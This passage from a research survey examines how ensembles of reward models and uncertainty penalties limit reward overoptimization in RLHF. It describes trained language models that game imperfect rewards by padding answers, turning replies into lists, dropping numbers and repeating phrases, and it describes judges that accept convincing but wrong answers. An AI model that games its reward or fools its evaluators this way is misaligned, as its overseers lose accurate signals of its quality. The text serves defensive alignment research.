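In best-of-N, averaging accounts for most of the improvement, contributing 7.8 of the 8.2 points above 50% at 44 million parameters and 22.3 of 23.8 at 1.3 billion. The penalty matters more in reinforcement learning, where averaging contributes only 0.8 of 9.0 points for the smallest reward models and 6.2 of 13.1 for the largest. Each row comes from one ensemble, and the reinforcement learning figures vary by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model the ensemble is compared with. The difference between best-of-N and reinforcement learning is still large enough to take seriously.

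The likely reason is that best-of-N chooses among answers the original model already writes, while reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of overrated answer common. Suppose five reward models score an answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Its mean score is 2, which beats an answer that all five score 1.5. Its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its pessimistic score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, and it loses to the other answer. Training on the mean would make such answers more probable for as long as the fifth model kept overrating them.

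The disagreement between the five reward models during training fits this explanation. With noisy labels, their variance rose about 2.5-fold when training used their mean reward, but only about 20% when training added a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. With clean labels, it almost tripled when training used the mean. The rise under the mean is more informative, because penalizing variance should keep it low whether or not quality improves.

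The win rates come from the end of training, so they include any decline after the peak. A developer who uses the mean and stops earlier might therefore get some of the penalty's advantage. Coste and colleagues also used the final gold score to choose the KL penalty for their main comparison and λ for best-of-N, which a developer without a gold judge could not do.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used the same control where true quality does not depend on a judge. They used five existing reward models to select among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems, then counted correct final answers. Selecting by the mean score gave 12 correct answers, while selecting by the minimum or with an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each. The best single model, chosen on other data, gave 9. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct,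 so every method failed on most of the problems where it could have selected a correct answer. A difference of one problem is no evidence for the penalty, but the test was also weak because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

### Ensemble size and the strength of the penalty

Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gap in final quality between three and four reward models, but usually little between four and five. Diminishing returns are to be expected if the members share some of their error. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and a private part that is independent of the others. For J members, Afrin and Shihab give

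error variance of the mean = Var(shared) + Var(private)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(private).

If both parts have a variance of 1, the error variance falls from 2 for a single model to 1.33 for three, 1.25 for four and 1.2 for five, but it never falls below 1, however many models are averaged. The shared part does not appear in the second formula, so it does not affect a penalty based on disagreement. In one of their tests with real reward models, averaging four reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would have.

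Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results, and ensembles improved them further. Ensembling helped even with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were almost as large as the language model they were used to train.

The results also changed little over a wide range of λ. Coste and colleagues conclude that there may be no need to tune it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, instead derive λ from the KL penalty. They imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of the reward r toward lower values but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst expected reward, including that payment, is

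−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. If r is normally distributed, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 1/(2β). The three rules that Coste and colleagues compared are special cases of this formula.

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty for simplicity, although the two need not match. With a coefficient of 0.01, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked well in best-of-N. The answer scored 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 would then receive 2 − 50 · 4 = −198 under the variance penalty, but 1.00 under the full formula. Even at β = 1, where λ is 0.5, the variance penalty gives 0 and the full formula 1.22. The results differ because a score above the mean adds as much to the variance as one equally far below it, so the single 6 lowers the penalized reward even though none of the five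 models scored the answer below 1.

Five members also give only a rough estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the estimate's standard error is √(2/4), or 71% of the true variance, so two equally uncertain answers can receive very different penalties by chance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses the minimum instead, partly because it is simpler, but the minimum of five scores is also noisy.

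### Retraining the reward models

In these experiments, the reward models stayed fixed while the language model changed. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept collecting new comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same 7-billion-parameter judge. In each of four rounds, they generated answers to 1,000 instructions with the current language model, labelled them with the judge, trained a new reward model and optimized the language model against it.

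Averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using only the latest model. Training one reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Taking the mean or minimum of the separate models' scores came close to this by the fourth round when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. Unlike the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, these included older members that were not trained on the newer kinds of answers, so disagreement between members may reflect outdated training as much as real uncertainty about quality.

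Gao and colleagues had predicted the benefit of retraining from their curve for reinforcement learning. If k rounds divide the same total distance d equally, the final gold score rises by

βd log k,

where β is now the coefficient of the curve's decline. A second round adds 0.69βd, but a fourth adds only 0.29βd. Wolf and colleagues also found that the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

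### Why random label errors favour an ensemble

When a quarter of the labels are swapped at random, the answer with the higher gold score in any pair still has a 75% chance of being labeled as preferred. With enough comparisons, a sufficiently flexible reward model would therefore learn to rank answers as the judge does. Dubois and colleagues, who used the same 25% rate in their simulator, call this noise unbiased for that reason.

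With limited data, a reward model fits some of the swapped labels and learns errors from them. Because the labels were swapped at random, these errors can easily depend on the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Five models trained on the same wrong labels may therefore make different errors. Averaging their scores reduces such errors, and a penalty for disagreement can lower the score where they occur. Consistent with this, the variance among the reward models was much higher from the start when the labels were noisy.

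Random label noise also seems to have caused much of the overoptimization that the ensembles prevented. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-N without swapped labels. Dubois and colleagues saw it with human preferences and with noisy simulated raters, but not when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied consistent labels. However, Gao and colleagues observed it even with noise-free labels, so noise is not the only cause.

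Human raters make another kind of error. In the AlpacaFarm data, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer containing a list 69% of the time. Some of these preferences are surely justified, but any excess is a bias that every reward model trained on the data can learn. Suppose raters overrate an answer by 0.5 points for every extra 100 words, and all five reward models learn this. Adding 400 words of padding then raises each model's score by 2 points. The mean and the minimum also rise by 2 and the variance stays the same, so the pessimistic scores rise as much as the mean does.

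The gold judge might not reveal this failure. It was trained on human preferences, so it may also score long answers higher, and the experiment would then count the padding as an improvement. Gao and colleagues identify this gap between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their design.

More realistic label errors would make the simulation a harder test. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, found that errors that depend on the example resemble human labels more closely than random swaps do. An experimenter could keep the 25% error rate but swap labels mainly in pairs where the worse answer is longer, and use a gold judge known not to favour length. The five reward models would then probably all score longer answers higher, so subtracting their disagreement would do little to stop the language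 model from writing longer answers.

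## Reward model ensembles tested on human preference data

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on people's judgements instead of simulated labels. They also varied the pretrained language model that each reward model starts from, which Coste and colleagues had kept fixed. Ensembles again did better than single reward models, but overoptimization was harder to prevent than in the simulation.

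### Twenty-five reward models per task

The experiment covers three tasks. For summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, the reward model learns from people's choices between two texts. For writing factually consistent news summaries, it learns from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

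A pretraining ensemble combines five reward models, one from each of the five pretrained models. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five that share one pretrained model, much like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. The combined reward was the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus one standard deviation, which is a lower confidence bound with k = 1.

Two larger models, rather than people, evaluated the optimized outputs. One was T5-XXL, a reward model fine-tuned on the same data as the small reward models. The other was PaLM 2, a general Google language model that was not trained on those data and was used to pick the better of two outputs.

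### A common zero for pairwise rewards

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged. Different models' scores may be offset by different constants.

Suppose one reward model scores answer A 3 and answer B 0, while a second scores them 1 and 2. The minimum is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. If the first model added 5 to every answer to this prompt, its scores would be 8 and 5, the minimum would be 1 for A and 2 for B, and B would win. A's mean is one point higher in both cases because the constant raises both answers equally. The median and the standard deviation have the same problem as the minimum, so a pessimistic score can depend on arbitrary constants unless the models share a common zero.

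Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point of the reward scale by adding a small penalty during training, equal to 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. The penalty is 1.69 for rewards of 8 and 5 but zero for rewards of 1.5 and −1.5, which have the same difference, so each model learns to centre its rewards near zero. The factual-consistency models are trained on labels for individual examples, so this penalty is unnecessary for them.

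### Equal accuracy, different favourites

On held-out comparisons, the 3-billion-parameter summarization models predicted the human choice 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25 models. They are interchangeable by this test, but much less so on summaries that one of them has selected. The table shows the average reward for a random summary and for the summary that one model chose as the best of 64.

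| Scored by | Random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Reward models from other pretraining runs showed only 76% of the gain, while those from the same run showed 89%. Checking a reward model against another with the same pretraining would therefore reveal less than half of the exaggeration that a differently pretrained model reveals. The true exaggeration may be larger still, since all the models were trained on the same human choices. Larger models did not close the gap, as differently pretrained models with 220 million parameters showed 80% of the gain.

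Two reward models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining. Reinforcement learning increased disagreement between the models' rankings, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### Averaging helps more than pessimism

In best-of-N selection, both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the selected output above an ordinary output of the starting model, so 50% would mean no improvement. Each selected output came from a pool of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies.

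| Reward used for selection | Summaries, 220 million | Summaries, 770 million | Summaries, 3 billion | Replies, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus deviation | 70.3% | 81.6% | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 72.1% | **85.0%** | **90.0%** | **81.6%** |
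| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus deviation | **73.1%** | 84.7% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretraining ensemble, median | 71.5% | 84.6% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

For summarization with the largest models, averaging over fine-tuning seeds adds 2.0 points, and varying the pretraining as well adds another 2.7. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average helps slightly with the smallest models but lowers the score by up to about two points with the largest. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem for small reward models. These results support using an ensemble but give little support for penalizing disagreement among its members.

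An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models performed almost the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries (85.0% and 85.3%) and slightly better on assistant replies (79.2% and 77.9%). The ensemble has somewhat more parameters in total.

### Overoptimization returns in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-N did. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model for each strength of the KL penalty. The table shows T5-XXL's average reward for assistant replies when the reward models had 220 million parameters. The penalty weakens from left to right.

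| Reward used for training | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | **1.51** | **1.75** | **1.22** |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Quality falls in every row once the penalty is weak enough. It declines least with the pretraining ensemble that uses the plain mean, and subtracting the standard deviation makes that decline worse. With larger reward models, quality did not decline for T5-XXL under pretraining ensembles, but it still did under some single models and fine-tuning ensembles.

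Penalizing disagreement had no consistent effect. At the weakest KL penalty tested for each combination of the two preference tasks and three sizes, penalizing disagreement improved the results of pretraining ensembles in two cases, worsened them in three and left them unchanged in one. It improved the results of fine-tuning ensembles in three cases and worsened them in three. It had worked better in the simulation by Coste and colleagues, possibly because random label noise produces the kind of errors that disagreement reveals. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried only one strength of disagreement penalty, so a better-tuned one might have helped more.

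### Exploits that every member rewards

To see what the ensembles had missed, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the trained models' outputs with the human preference data. They used the mean of a pretraining ensemble with 770 million parameters per member and found five large shifts:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists. In the human data, lists make up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies.
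- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that these summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- The news summaries also contained far fewer numbers.

The last two easily earn a high score from a factual-consistency model, because a summary without numbers can't get a number wrong. This may be why ensembles were only slightly better than single models in that task.

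The outputs had moved far outside the range of texts that people had compared. People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies. Longer summaries and lists are not necessarily worse, though, and no human raters confirmed that these were.

Models trained against the individual members showed the same shifts in length and use of numbers, so penalizing disagreement between members could hardly have prevented those shifts. The evidence is less clear for lists, because only three of the five members brought the share of lists to about 50%, so a penalty might have had some effect.

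### Why disagreement gives no warning far from the data

Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries within the usual range, and five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. One extra sentence raises the mean reward by 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and ten raise it by 10, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The mean minus one standard deviation rises by 0.86 for one extra sentence and by 8.6 for ten, so the pessimistic reward also favours endless summaries. The penalty weight k, which multiplies the standard deviation, would have to exceed about 7 to stop this.

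When disagreement is measured by predicted preferences instead of rewards, it nearly disappears as the summary gets longer. With one extra sentence, the five models predict a 69% to 77% probability that people will prefer the longer summary. With ten extra sentences, all five predict a probability above 99.9%.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failure in similar terms. Earlier work found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model is undecided, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization pushes outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues expect that Monte Carlo dropout may fail in the same way, because it also ignores distance from the training data. COMET's dropout uncertainty fits this expectation, since it fell when the metric moved from news to TED talks.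 They suggest using a method that explicitly represents distance from the training data.

Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no calculation based only on reward models' scores can distinguish an error shared by all the models from a real difference in quality. If five models all overrate a padded answer by two points, their scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and the models had scored it correctly. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

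### An earlier negative result

The idea that shared pretraining makes reward models too similar comes from Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each member had a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted double.

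They first used the ensemble's disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label. The method repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and picked the one on which the members disagreed most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

This could have happened because all comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second test in which they knew the correct probabilities. They trained one reward model on all the data, used it to label the comparisons, and measured how far an ensemble's predictions were from that model's. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and highest, at 0.36, with 42 members.

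A correlation of 0.36 is weak, and reaching it took 42 ensemble members, which is discouraging for using disagreement as a penalty. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough, and they suggest pretraining several language models instead. Eisenstein and colleagues later pretrained five models and found the expected improvement, but the models had the same architecture and source of web text, and they still shared many errors.

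### What a judge trained on the same data missed

The results of reinforcement learning with the 3-billion-parameter reward models depended on the judge. Quality as scored by T5-XXL mostly kept rising as the KL penalty weakened, but the win rate under PaLM 2 fell as the trained model moved further from its starting point. T5-XXL was trained on the same human preference data as the reward models, so it probably gave high scores to some of the same exploits. PaLM 2's ratings did confirm the benefit of ensembles in best-of-N. Single reward models were significantly worse than ensembles on both preference tasks, and pretraining ensembles were significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles on summaries but not on assistant replies.

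A larger judge is therefore not enough if it shares training data with the reward model being optimized. Separate training data is not enough either if the two models share pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues criticize an earlier study on this second point. It trained one reward model for optimization and another for measurement on separate halves of its human data, but both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the study may have understated the problem.

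*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains one reward model with eight internal sub-networks, called experts, and then merges them by a weighted average of their parameters. In reinforcement learning, the merged models generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models combined by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, but their scores also peaked and then declined. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so its scores may understate the decline. All eight experts start as copies of the same network, so their diversity comes only from fine-tuning.

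*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family and tracks the gap between its scores and the training judge's. According to the paper, a fixed bias in either judge can't widen this gap, because it shifts that judge's scores by the same amount throughout training. This is true of general leniency, but the effect of a preference for long answers grows as training makes the answers longer.

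Even an unrelated judge makes errors, and Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. If the judge underrates an answer by two points, every reward model appears to overrate it by two. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. The covariance between the ensemble's errors measured against one judge and those measured against the other then leaves out both judges' noise. The safest second judge is an exact check, such as the known answer to a math problem.

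### Ensembles from different model families

Reward models from different developers should differ more than five T5 models do. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the base model has a lasting effect on the reward model. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data favoured "Freedom". In controlled training on about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two families narrowed at first but did not disappear. Neither answer is a mistake, but a penalty for disagreement would lower the scores of both. Some of the added diversity therefore reflects different values, not errors that a pessimistic score should avoid.

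Studies of language-model judges measure how far their errors overlap. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total to five. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so that 21 judges count as 2.6. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set.

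More capable judges had more errors in common. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Wrong reference labels may account for part of this, since every judge that answers correctly is then marked wrong. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight model averaged only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best frontier models alone, so greater independence did not make up for lower accuracy.

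In two experiments, researchers optimized against ensembles of models from different families and checked the results against known answers to grade-school math problems. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families whether each answer was correct, and used the average logarithm of their probabilities for "Yes" as the reward. This rule is already fairly pessimistic. If three models give 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward corresponds to a probability of 0.29, while the plain average is 0.68. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising.

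Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own judgements of its answers, in a format that left it little room to reason. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then applied a strict minimum across judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, accepting only answers that all three approved. In one run, this rule accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after it. Over three runs, the figure after training averaged 65%.

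Correlated errors explain only part of that failure. Most of it came from each judge accepting too many wrong answers on its own. In the single run, the three judges separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers after training, so all three would have accepted 47% even if their errors had been independent. Training directly against the minimum did not help either.

Zhou also proves that, if all the judges respond to the same impression of plausibility, no rule that counts approval in an answer's favour can reject answers that every judge finds convincing. A lower confidence bound is not such a rule, because one judge's high score can increase the spread enough to lower the bound. It still fails on these answers, because there is no spread to subtract when all the judges approve.

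In both experiments, giving the judge better evidence helped. Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer for 1% of the training prompts, which largely prevented the collapse. Zhou had the judge commit to its own solution before using the one it was checking, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1.2%.

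## Cheaper uncertainty penalties in reinforcement learning

An ensemble of five full reward models takes five times the memory of one and scores every answer five times. These demands are heavy in reinforcement learning, where one training run can involve 100,000 answers. In early 2024, three research groups proposed ways to estimate a reward's uncertainty using mostly a single model.

### Several adapters on one shared model

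A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a pretrained model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Where a layer multiplies its input z by a large matrix W, the adapted layer computes Wz + BAz, where A and B are thin matrices that add few parameters. Several adapters can share one copy of W. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five adapters as a reward ensemble. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, they trained only 1.25% of the parameters.

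Adapters that differed only in their random starting weights were too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates. Zhai and colleagues therefore stack the five adapters' A matrices into one tall matrix and train the adapters to increase the ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If two adapters' A matrices each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and √2 when they are at right angles.

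This makes the adapters' weights differ, but their rewards may still agree. The preference loss applies only to the adapters' average reward, so no single adapter has to fit the human choices. Some of the spread between their rewards may therefore come from the forced diversity rather than from a lack of data.

The language model is then trained on the reward

r − β₂(u − ū),

where r is the mean of the five rewards, u their standard deviation and ū the average u of all earlier answers. Since ū is the same for every answer, it does not affect their ranking.

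Zhai and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty is weak where it matters most. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is proportional to log(p/p₀), where p is the answer's probability under the trained model and p₀ its probability under the starting model. If a bad answer has a p₀ of two in a million and a p of one in a million, the logarithm is −0.69, and the penalty becomes a bonus. They instead use the squared logarithm, which is never negative, alongside the uncertainty penalty.

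In their main test, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model with 350 million parameters. A 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and measured the results. Training on the mean of the diverse adapters still led to significant overoptimization. Adding the penalty stopped it in an experiment with four random seeds. The gold score rose while the reward model's own score fell, as expected if most of the lost reward was false. However, Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also have discouraged unfamiliar answers regardless of their quality.

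The evidence for the diversity term is weaker. The term did not change the summarization reward model's accuracy of 69.7%, and it raised the accuracy of the larger reward model for assistant replies from 71.0% to 72.0%. The calibration test used only the mean rewards, so it did not test whether u predicts errors. The change in u during training is more relevant. With ordinary adapters, u rose steeply up to a KL divergence of about 50, which made good answers hard to distinguish from the overoptimized ones that came later. With diverse adapters, it rose gradually throughout.

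### A range of plausible weights around one adapter

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, need only one adapter. After training it as usual, they estimate which other weights would have fitted the comparisons almost as well. This is a Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible weights as a normal distribution centred on the trained ones, with covariance

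Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹.

H measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change, and λ comes from a prior that favours small weights. If g is the gradient of an answer's reward with respect to the weights, the variance of that reward is approximately gᵀΣg.

Suppose an adapter has two weights, and H + λI has the value 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The comparisons determine the first weight well, with a variance of 0.01, but the second has a variance of 1. If an answer's reward changes by 2 for each unit of the first weight, the reward's standard deviation is 0.2. If it instead changes by 2 for each unit of the second weight, the standard deviation is 2. This method leaves the reward itself unchanged, whereas dropout made COMET's scores less accurate.

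Yang and colleagues tested this in best-of-N selection with the same judge and the same 12,500 answers per prompt as Coste and colleagues. Their reward model had 70 million parameters. They subtracted either k standard deviations or k times the variance, trying a range of values for k. Both penalties reduced overoptimization and performed about equally well, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially at a small KL divergence.

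Squaring may explain this, since it shrinks standard deviations below one and enlarges those above one. The variance penalty therefore barely penalizes fairly familiar answers, which make up most of the candidates when N is small.

It also has some theoretical support here. Hahami and colleagues' formula reduces to a variance penalty when the reward is normally distributed, as it is under a Laplace approximation. But when they start from Bayesian inference instead of an adversary, they get the same formula with the opposite sign, which adds the variance as a bonus, so we can't decide from the mathematics alone whether uncertainty should count against an answer.

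Averaging several reward models clearly improved the results, and adding the Laplace penalty improved them further. Yang and colleagues divide the sum of the n models' variances by n², which assumes independent errors and ignores disagreement between the models' scores. If five models score an answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the formula gives only 0.2, although the scores have a variance of 4.

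The paper's results section covers only best-of-N, but the conclusion reports that the method also reached the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In an example of reinforcement learning without an uncertainty penalty, an overtrained model was asked for a company that gives back to the community and repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

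### Distance from the training data in the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use an even simpler source. A reward model turns each answer into a vector e, its last-layer embedding, and multiplies it by a weight vector φ to get the reward. They assume that the embedding is reliable, since it comes from extensive pretraining, and that most of the error is in φ, which the model learns from the comparisons alone. The uncertainty is then

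U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all training answers,

where b sets the size of the margin.

Suppose 99 training answers have the embedding (1, 0), three have (0, 1), and λ is 1. M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. A new answer with the embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with (0, 1) has 0.5b. The uncertainty is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of similar training answers, as is the penalty in offline reinforcement learning. The method computes M⁻¹ only once, so it adds little computation per answer.

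The formula comes from a theorem about infinitely wide networks, and the theorem's error bound includes another constant that the method omits. Zhang and colleagues choose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, so the margin's coverage is unknown. The method can also fail if the embedding represents a bizarre answer much like an ordinary one.

In a simulation with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 30% wrong labels, the uncertainty rose as the reward model's score moved away from the gold score. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, which has a similar total size, tracked this gap less well, particularly for summaries, and using five such models did not fix this. The result supports Eisenstein and colleagues' earlier recommendation to measure distance from the training data, which they made because the models in an ensemble share errors.

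### One worst case for all answers

Coste, Eisenstein, Zhai and their colleagues all penalize each answer separately. Zhang and colleagues object to this because it assumes the worst error for every answer at once, even when no single reward function could contain all those errors.

Suppose one entry of the embedding is +1 for formal answers and −1 for informal ones, and the correct weight for this entry is uncertain by 0.5. A penalty computed separately for each answer subtracts 0.5 points from every answer. But if the weight is too high by 0.5, it raises the scores of formal answers by 0.5 and lowers those of informal ones by 0.5. A language model that writes equal numbers of both still gets the correct average reward, so this uncertainty is no reason to lower that average.

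Their alternative, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), looks for the weight vector within the margin that is worst for the language model as a whole. It also subtracts the average reward of some reference answers, such as those that people preferred in the training data. If g is the average embedding of the model's answers minus that of the reference answers, the worst case is

g·φ − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

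The penalty depends on how far the model's average answer has moved from the reference answers in directions that the training data cover poorly. It is never larger than the average of separate penalties for each answer, because an average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths. However, errors that cancel in the average remain in the individual answers, so an underrated answer for one user doesn't help another user who receives an overrated one.

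In a test on human preference data, GPT-4 compared the resulting models' outputs once in each order. Three people decided the cases where the two results conflicted or GPT-4 rated the outputs as tied. The table gives wins and losses on 200 prompts for assistant replies and 100 for summaries. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Replies: wins and losses | Summaries: wins and losses |
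|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against ordinary PPO | 33.5% and 27.0% | 50% and 30% |
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31.0% and 20.0% | 75% and 18% |
| AdvPO against separate penalties | 36.0% and 24.5% | 67% and 30% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5% and 25.0% | 55% and 39% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% and 30.5% | 74% and 17% |
| AdvPO against a penalized adapter ensemble | 65.5% and 19.0% | 84% and 16% |

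The first three rows use the same last-layer uncertainty, so the third seems to support the objection to separate penalties. But AdvPO also had the reference answers, which made a large difference for summaries. Testing the objection alone would require comparing AdvPO without reference answers against separate penalties, and that comparison is missing. When both sides had reference answers, the uncertainty method led by less than two standard errors on each task. The adapter ensemble in the last row was Zhang and colleagues' own implementation of Zhai and colleagues' method.

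### A minimum value for unsupported words

Both kinds of penalty also lower the reward of fairly ordinary answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, published in March 2025, tries to avoid this by dividing tokens into supported and unsupported ones. It gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's own training answers. A token is supported if this output gives it a probability above a threshold of one in 10,000. When the language model writes an unsupported token, training assigns the lowest possible value to the text at that point. Supported tokens get no direct penalty, although their value falls if unsupported tokens are likely to follow.

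The paper tested whether support predicts the reward model's reliability on answers generated during training. In three runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons between supported answers, but on only 58% to 62% of comparisons between unsupported answers. This is stronger evidence than the uncertainty correlations for translation metrics, which came from unoptimized texts.

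The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They compared their method, BSPO, with ensembles of four reward models that used either the variance penalty or the lowest score in the ensemble. BSPO reached the highest gold score at all three reward model sizes and did not decline afterward, while most of the other methods overoptimized. With the variance penalty, answers grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under ordinary PPO, but using the lowest score produced shorter answers.

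In a further test, GPT-4o replaced human judges, and the researchers converted its verdicts to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The starting model had a rating of 1,178.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| Ensemble minimum | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| BSPO | **1,225** | **1,254** |

The minimum largely prevented the decline, but it gained much less than BSPO. At the end, GPT-4o preferred BSPO's answers to the minimum's in 57% of comparisons. This test did not include the variance penalty.

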